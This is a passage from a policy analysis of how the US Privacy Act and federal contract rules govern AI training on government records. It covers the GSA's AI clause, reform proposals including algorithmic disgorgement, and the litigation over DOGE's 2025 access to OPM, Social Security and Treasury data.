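The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has been turning the memo into a standard contract term, clause 552.239-7001. The first draft, published in March 2026, barred contractors from using government data to train or improve AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). GSA published a second draft on 17 June, which applied only when a large language model processed government data and exempted models built into common products such as word processors. *GSA Seeks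 Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that "Government Data" in this draft included personal information, anything officials submit to the model and anything the model produces. The draft still prohibited training on those data, according to PubKGroup.

GSA has issued the clause as a "deviation", which lets the agency use new contract terms before completing rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause was due to take effect on 19 October 2026, with some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). If the June wording on training survived those changes, the clause bars a contractor that runs benefit records through its language model from using them to improve its own products.

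The clause would still leave a lot of training uncovered. It applies only to GSA contracts and language models, so it would not cover a small model that scores claims from a table. It also would not cover a company that receives a dataset as a research partner or downloads it from a public portal, and those arrangements are closer to the ones in the AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission.

Agencies also have little guidance on the technical risks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges that a panel of 12 experts had identified (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The guidance gave direction on finding skilled staff and on expanding the use of AI with privacy protections in place, but it did not fully address the other eight challenges or specify the known privacy risks that agencies should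 consider in their policies. GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps through new guidance or by helping agencies share what they know, and OMB did not comment. GAO was comparing documents, so its finding does not show that any agency has leaked data through a model.

### Proposed reforms

EPIC's consent rule would cover all AI training on personal records, including training by an agency's own staff, which the Act now barely restricts. EPIC would also limit need-to-know access to what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to an employee's duties, narrow the routine-use exception, and let courts order agencies to stop violations.

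The last of these seems the easiest to defend, since a right is not worth much if nobody can enforce it in time. The consent rule is more doubtful. Asking for consent at collection does nothing for the ten million people already in the file, and it may not do much for new applicants. The 1977 commission thought informed consent "means little" when people have no choice but to let institutions use their records. Alexandra Givens of CDT later made a similar point to Congress about online services. Someone applying for food assistance may well tick a consent box because she thinks she will lose the money if she refuses. Congress could forbid agencies to penalise a refusal, but that would help only applicants who knew about the ban and believed it.

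Trahan's office received EPIC's comments and took a different approach. Its blueprint would replace the need-to-know and routine-use exceptions with a list of permitted purposes written by Congress. It would keep the consent requirement for high-risk disclosures and drop it for low-risk ones. The blueprint mentions AI training only in passing, for example in a remark that outside experts feared DOGE's data would be used to train commercial models. It has no specific rule for training, so whether an agency needed consent would depend on how Congress rated the risk.

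The argument for lighter rules on low-risk uses is that the Act already hinders such uses. Trahan's office says that public notices often take months or years to update, and that agencies under pressure buy data from brokers instead of getting it from each other. The Labor Department awarded the data company LexisNexis a $1.2 billion contract, later reduced to $528 million, to prevent unemployment fraud, although the blueprint does not show that Privacy Act paperwork caused that purchase. EPIC replies that some friction is necessary and that the exceptions already allow legitimate disclosures. There is some evidence for EPIC's view in a Department of Agriculture system that finds people enrolled in SNAP in two states at once. The system compares scrambled identifiers, so the central database never holds names or Social Security numbers. The department published the notice in February 2023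 and had the system running a year later.

For training, grading by risk looks better than requiring consent every time. An agency could build an overpayment model with a few dozen weights without writing to ten million people, but would still face strict rules before releasing a language model trained on caseworkers' notes. The drawback is that Congress would have to do a lot of work to assign a risk level to every statutory purpose, and the blueprint explicitly rejects leaving that job to OMB. EPIC's rule is much simpler to write, and Congress could pass it sooner.

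The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require the deletion of models that agencies or companies build with unlawfully obtained data, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. An agency could delay deletion for up to 90 days if losing the model would seriously disrupt essential services, and could extend the delay once with a federal judge's approval. Models that contained only a trivial amount of unlawful data could qualify for an exception. The Federal Trade Commission already uses this remedy against companies. In 2021, it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition models built from users' pictures.

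Unlike small fines or hard-to-win damages, this would remove the incentive to train first and argue about the law later. But the proposal also covers models that someone merely ran on unlawfully obtained data. Read literally, if an official pasted a stolen tax file into a commercial chatbot, the company would have to delete the chatbot even though its weights had not changed. The Center accepts that vendors' duties need careful tailoring, and limiting the rule to models trained on the data would solve most of this problem. The proposal would also have agencies remove decisions that relied on the unlawful data, which could take benefits away from people who were entitled to them. If the developer has already published the weights, a deletion order will not recover copies that others have downloaded.

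## What did DOGE's access to agency data show about AI training?

The Privacy Act lets agency staff see records they need for their work, a rule that DOGE's access to agency data severely tested in 2025. The lawsuits that followed produced good evidence about who could see personal records, but much less about where the records went or whether anyone used them in AI.

### Where the records went

The best-established case is at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the government's personnel files. In *Opinion and Order*, Judge Denise Cote (2025) found that in January 2025 OPM began giving DOGE staff broad access to systems holding records on tens of millions of current, former and aspiring federal workers. She wrote that OPM had broken the law and bypassed its own cybersecurity practices, and that no one had shown a credible need for the access.

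The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland recorded in a related case that DOGE staff also had access to data at the Treasury and the Education Department. The student-loan files include borrowers' incomes, citizenship status and details of their relatives' finances. The Treasury records belong to the bureau that sends out most federal payments. EPIC's *Challenge to DOGE’s Unlawful Seizure of Payment System Data Advances* (2026) repeats the allegations in its lawsuit that DOGE seized "full access" to the payment systems and that civil servants who protested lost their jobs.

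By February 2025, according to GZERO Media's *Elon Musk’s government takeover is powered by AI*, DOGE staff had reportedly fed sensitive Education Department data, including identifiable student-loan information, into AI software through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The department replied that DOGE staff had the necessary clearances and that there was "nothing inappropriate or nefarious going on". In the statement GZERO quotes, it neither confirmed nor denied using AI. If the report is right, DOGE staff were inputting data, not training a model.

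On 20 March 2025, Trump signed an executive order against "information silos", records that agencies keep separate from each other. EFF quotes the order's demand for "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" and says the demand extends to state governments. EFF also points out that the order cannot override privacy laws passed by Congress. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) noted press reports that DOGE might be building a central database, and said earlier governments had also tried to integrate data on a large scale. The government denies that any such "mega-database" exists.

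The data was hardest to trace at the Social Security Administration. Charles Borges, its former chief data officer, alleged in 2025 that DOGE had copied agency data, including personal details, into a cloud environment without government security protections or independent oversight. Social Security officials had said there was no evidence that DOGE had compromised personal data. But in January 2026 the Justice Department corrected earlier testimony and admitted that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through Cloudflare, an outside service the agency had not approved for this. *DOJ Court Filing Validates Social Security Whistleblower’s Claims*, published by Whistleblower Network News, reasonably describes this as partial confirmation of Borges's allegations.

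The Justice Department's lawyers also told the court that the agency could not determine what data had gone to Cloudflare or "whether the data still exist on the server", as quoted by Rep. Larson's office. Two DOGE workers had been in touch with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. One signed an agreement with the group and may have matched Social Security data to voter rolls, according to The Week's *DOGE shared Social Security data, DOJ says*. The agency had "not yet seen evidence" that the group received any data, according to the filing quoted by AARP.

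The most alarming claim is still unproven. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE software engineer working for a government contractor had told co-workers he had two restricted Social Security databases, at least one of them on a thumb drive. He allegedly planned to share data with his new employer. The Social Security Administration says that it, the engineer and the company have all refuted this, according to AP's *Social Security watchdog opens probe into alleged misuse of data*. The agency's inspector general is investigating, and GAO has been separately auditing DOGE's access to data.

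### What the courts decided

EPIC, EFF and a group of unions and associations each helped bring one of the three main lawsuits. All three raise much the same Privacy Act question, which is whether DOGE staff were employees of the agency and needed its records for their duties. If so, the need-to-know exception covered them; otherwise, the agency disclosed the records unlawfully.

EFF and its co-counsel have had the clearest win, in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Office of Personnel Management*, which they filed on 11 February 2025 for two unions and individual workers. The government argued that the people with access were OPM employees who needed it to modernise the agency's computer systems and to be ready for future tasks. Judge Cote blocked the access in June 2025. On 20 October 2026 she ruled that OPM had violated the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure and its requirement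 to keep records secure (Trujillo, 2026, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*).

Cote's main reason was that earlier modernisation projects at OPM had not needed personal information, and the government never explained why this one did. She also found nothing in the record to show that modernisation had prompted the access, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). Democracy Defenders Fund's *Big Win for Federal Workers* (2026), a statement from co-counsel, quotes her remark that the defendants "barely defend its legality".

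The government defeated a separate claim that DOGE had acted beyond its legal powers. It also told the court that no DOGE staff still had access and that OPM had found no evidence that anyone extracted the data, and argued that this left nothing for the court to do (The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026) summarises both sides). Cote disagreed, because the closure of DOGE's temporary organisation in July 2026 had not ended the work set out in the president's original order, and the same conduct could recur. She has yet to decide on a remedy. The workers want her to order the deletion of any extracted data. In EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also asked her to stop OPM from using employees' "need to be prepared" for future events as a reason to give them access to records.

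The Social Security case has gone less well for the challengers, a union and two other groups together representing about 7 million Americans. The government argued that DOGE staff needed the data to find fraud and modernise old systems. Judge Ellen Hollander restricted DOGE's access in April 2025, and the full Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, at first refused to lift the restrictions. Judge Robert King wrote that DOGE had wider access than all but the agency's most trusted employees, and that the record showed "no need for such access" (Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025)).

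The Supreme Court then suspended the injunction in June 2025 while the appeal continued, which let DOGE staff back into the records. This interim order did not finally decide whether the access was lawful. On 10 April 2026 the Fourth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case back to Hollander. A divided court held that the challengers had not shown that irreparable harm was likely, but it considered only the evidence that Hollander had when she issued the injunction (Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026)). That evidence predated the government's admissions about Cloudflare by nine months.

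Hollander has since allowed the challengers to gather evidence on whether DOGE disobeyed her earlier orders to stop accessing the data. The government asked her to rescind that decision, but she refused on 26 June (Hollander, 2026, *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*). She has not made a final ruling on whether the access was legal.

EPIC's own suit, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, is at an earlier stage. EPIC and an anonymous federal worker sued OPM, the Treasury and DOGE on 10 February 2025. Judge Rossie Alston refused them an early injunction but warned that more evidence of disclosure could change the outcome, according to EPIC's account of the ruling. On 29 July 2026 he rejected the government's motion to dismiss. The government had argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing and had not stated a valid claim, according to FedScoop's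 *Judge rejects move to dismiss case on DOGE access to Treasury, OPM*. The ruling lets EPIC try to prove its case but does not settle whether DOGE staff needed the records.

Other rulings have favoured the government. In August 2025 a Fourth Circuit panel voted 2–1 to lift a block on DOGE's access at the Education Department, the Treasury and OPM (Deppisch, Wallace and Mears 2025). The panel thought that making DOGE staff explain in advance exactly what they needed would demand "something just short of clairvoyance" (The Jackpot's *DOGE Can Maintain Access to Federal Personnel Data, Court Rules*). In spring 2026 the full court refused the unions' request to rehear the case. In March 2026 a judge in Washington ruled for the government in a separate case about Treasury payment data, because the unions had not identified a final agency action to challenge (Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats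 Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026)).

The disagreement between Cote and the Fourth Circuit panel matters a lot for AI because people who build models often ask for a whole file, not knowing in advance which fields will be useful. Under the panel's view, an agency could probably justify this by pointing to a legitimate project. Cote's reasoning would require the agency to explain why the project needs records that identify people, and often it could not, since a claimant's name or Social Security number rarely helps to predict anything. Cote's question seems the better one for training. The panel has a point that engineers must inspect an unfamiliar system before they know what is wrong with it, but they don't need to know what is wrong to explain why they need the names as well.

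### From access to training

In February 2025, Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at EPIC, told GZERO Media, "Many AI systems use input data to expand their training datasets." She was concerned that someone could then expose the training data or misuse it further.

Her warning is correct about AI products in general, but it applies to the Education Department's data only if the provider kept the data for training. Business cloud services commonly promise not to train on customers' data without permission, while some consumer chatbots train on conversations unless the user opts out. So the reported use of Azure is probably less worrying than an official pasting loan files into a free chatbot would be. The terms DOGE staff used are not public, and OMB told agencies to bar vendors from such training only two months after the report.

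The court findings and the government's admissions concern access, sharing and security. They do not establish that xAI (the AI company Elon Musk founded) or anyone else trained a model on records DOGE obtained. Musk led DOGE while owning a company that needed training data. That conflict of interest is a good reason to investigate, but it is not evidence that DOGE's data went to xAI.

OPM looked for signs that anyone had extracted data and says it found none. That is some evidence that no data was taken, although OPM was a defendant at the time. The Social Security Administration cannot say what left its systems. Anyone who obtained a copy could train a model on it without leaving any trace at the agency. Testing a suspect model would help only if the model reproduced a record that had never been public. Failure to reproduce one would prove little, because models memorise only some of their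 training data. Hollander's inquiry and the GAO audit may do more to establish who took copies.

The lawsuits are evidence of how quickly the courts can act. Cote issued an injunction about five months after DOGE staff first got access, and her final ruling 21 months after they got it. In that time, a company with a copy of the personnel files could have trained a model and published its weights. The workers have asked for the extracted data to be deleted, but that would leave any such model in place.

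Larry Ellison, the founder of the database company Oracle, called on 12 February 2025 for the government to unify its databases for a massive AI-training effort, according to a timeline entry in Unbreaking's *Data Security*. The entry is only one sentence long, and Ellison may have meant giving an already trained model access to the combined data. Either way, the government would first have to consolidate its records, and Oracle sells software for doing that. Ellison's call shows that the idea had a powerful supporter, but it is not evidence about what DOGE did.

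### The wider objection to combining records

EFF's and CDT's main concern about this period is data consolidation, and their arguments would apply even if no one used AI. In a June 2025 article, EFF mainly argues that it is dangerous for the government to pool data and use them for purposes unrelated to why it collected them. EFF imagines officials considering a researcher's grant topics when deciding whether to renew a passport. A less speculative example is the use of tax records to find people for immigration enforcement, which EFF says the administration ordered. *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026), written for EFF, describes three waves of consolidation: first DOGE, then agencies sharing data with the immigration enforcement agency ICE, and then the government attempting to use data to purge state voter rolls.

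A Homeland Security tool called SAVE is an example of such reuse. The government created it to provide information about foreign-born people, then changed it in 2025 to also return information about citizens born in the United States. By that September, states had run more than 33 million voters through it to look for noncitizens, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). EPIC describes a lawsuit in which a coalition alleges that DOGE, Homeland Security and Social Security secretly merged personal data into "Interagency Databases".

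Errors become more serious when agencies use data this way. If a check of 33 million voters had an error rate of one in a thousand, it would be wrong about 33,000 people, some of whom might have to prove their citizenship to stay registered. In a July 2026 report, *What Is a Database?*, CDT argued that AI tools can magnify the mistakes common in large government datasets by producing false matches that officials cannot easily explain, according to StateScoop's *Governments must consider risks to privacy, civil rights before consolidating data*.

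CDT's report also weakens one of the government's answers, that it has no mega-database. Agencies can copy records into one central "warehouse", or leave them where they are and let officials search across all of them, which CDT calls a federated system. CDT argues that both create similar risks if people who had no part in collecting the data get unrestricted access. So even without a mega-database, an official may be able to look up records held in many separate systems.

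EFF also predicts that people who fear how the government will use their information will stop asking for help, and CDT thinks the same fear could discourage people from claiming benefits or paying taxes. This is plausible, especially for immigrant families, but the effect is hard to measure because people who never apply leave no record of why.

The objection to reuse applies directly to AI training, since training is also a new purpose. The objection about surveillance applies less well, because an official can search a combined database for a particular family's address, while a small model that predicts overpayments cannot be used to find where the family lives. EFF warns of a super database that officials might query with AI, but that would involve giving data to a model as input rather than training a model on it.

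The case for sharing records is strongest for detecting fraud. An agency can't discover that someone is claiming the same benefit in two states without comparing the two lists, and keeping the lists separate protects people who commit fraud as well as everyone else. CDT accepts much of this in its report, which says that limited, targeted sharing can reduce paperwork, improve services and help prevent fraud, according to MeriTalk. Modernisation is also a legitimate aim, since old systems can fail the people who depend on them, but engineers can do much of that work with masked or artificial records.

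CDT therefore asks agencies to define the purpose of each sharing project, use as little data as possible, and set up ways to find and correct mistakes. It also asks that any AI system involved have safeguards and oversight from more than one agency. The existing SNAP check for people enrolled in two states, which compares scrambled identifiers, meets the first two conditions well. DOGE's access at OPM met neither, because the government could not say why DOGE staff needed the personal information they could see.
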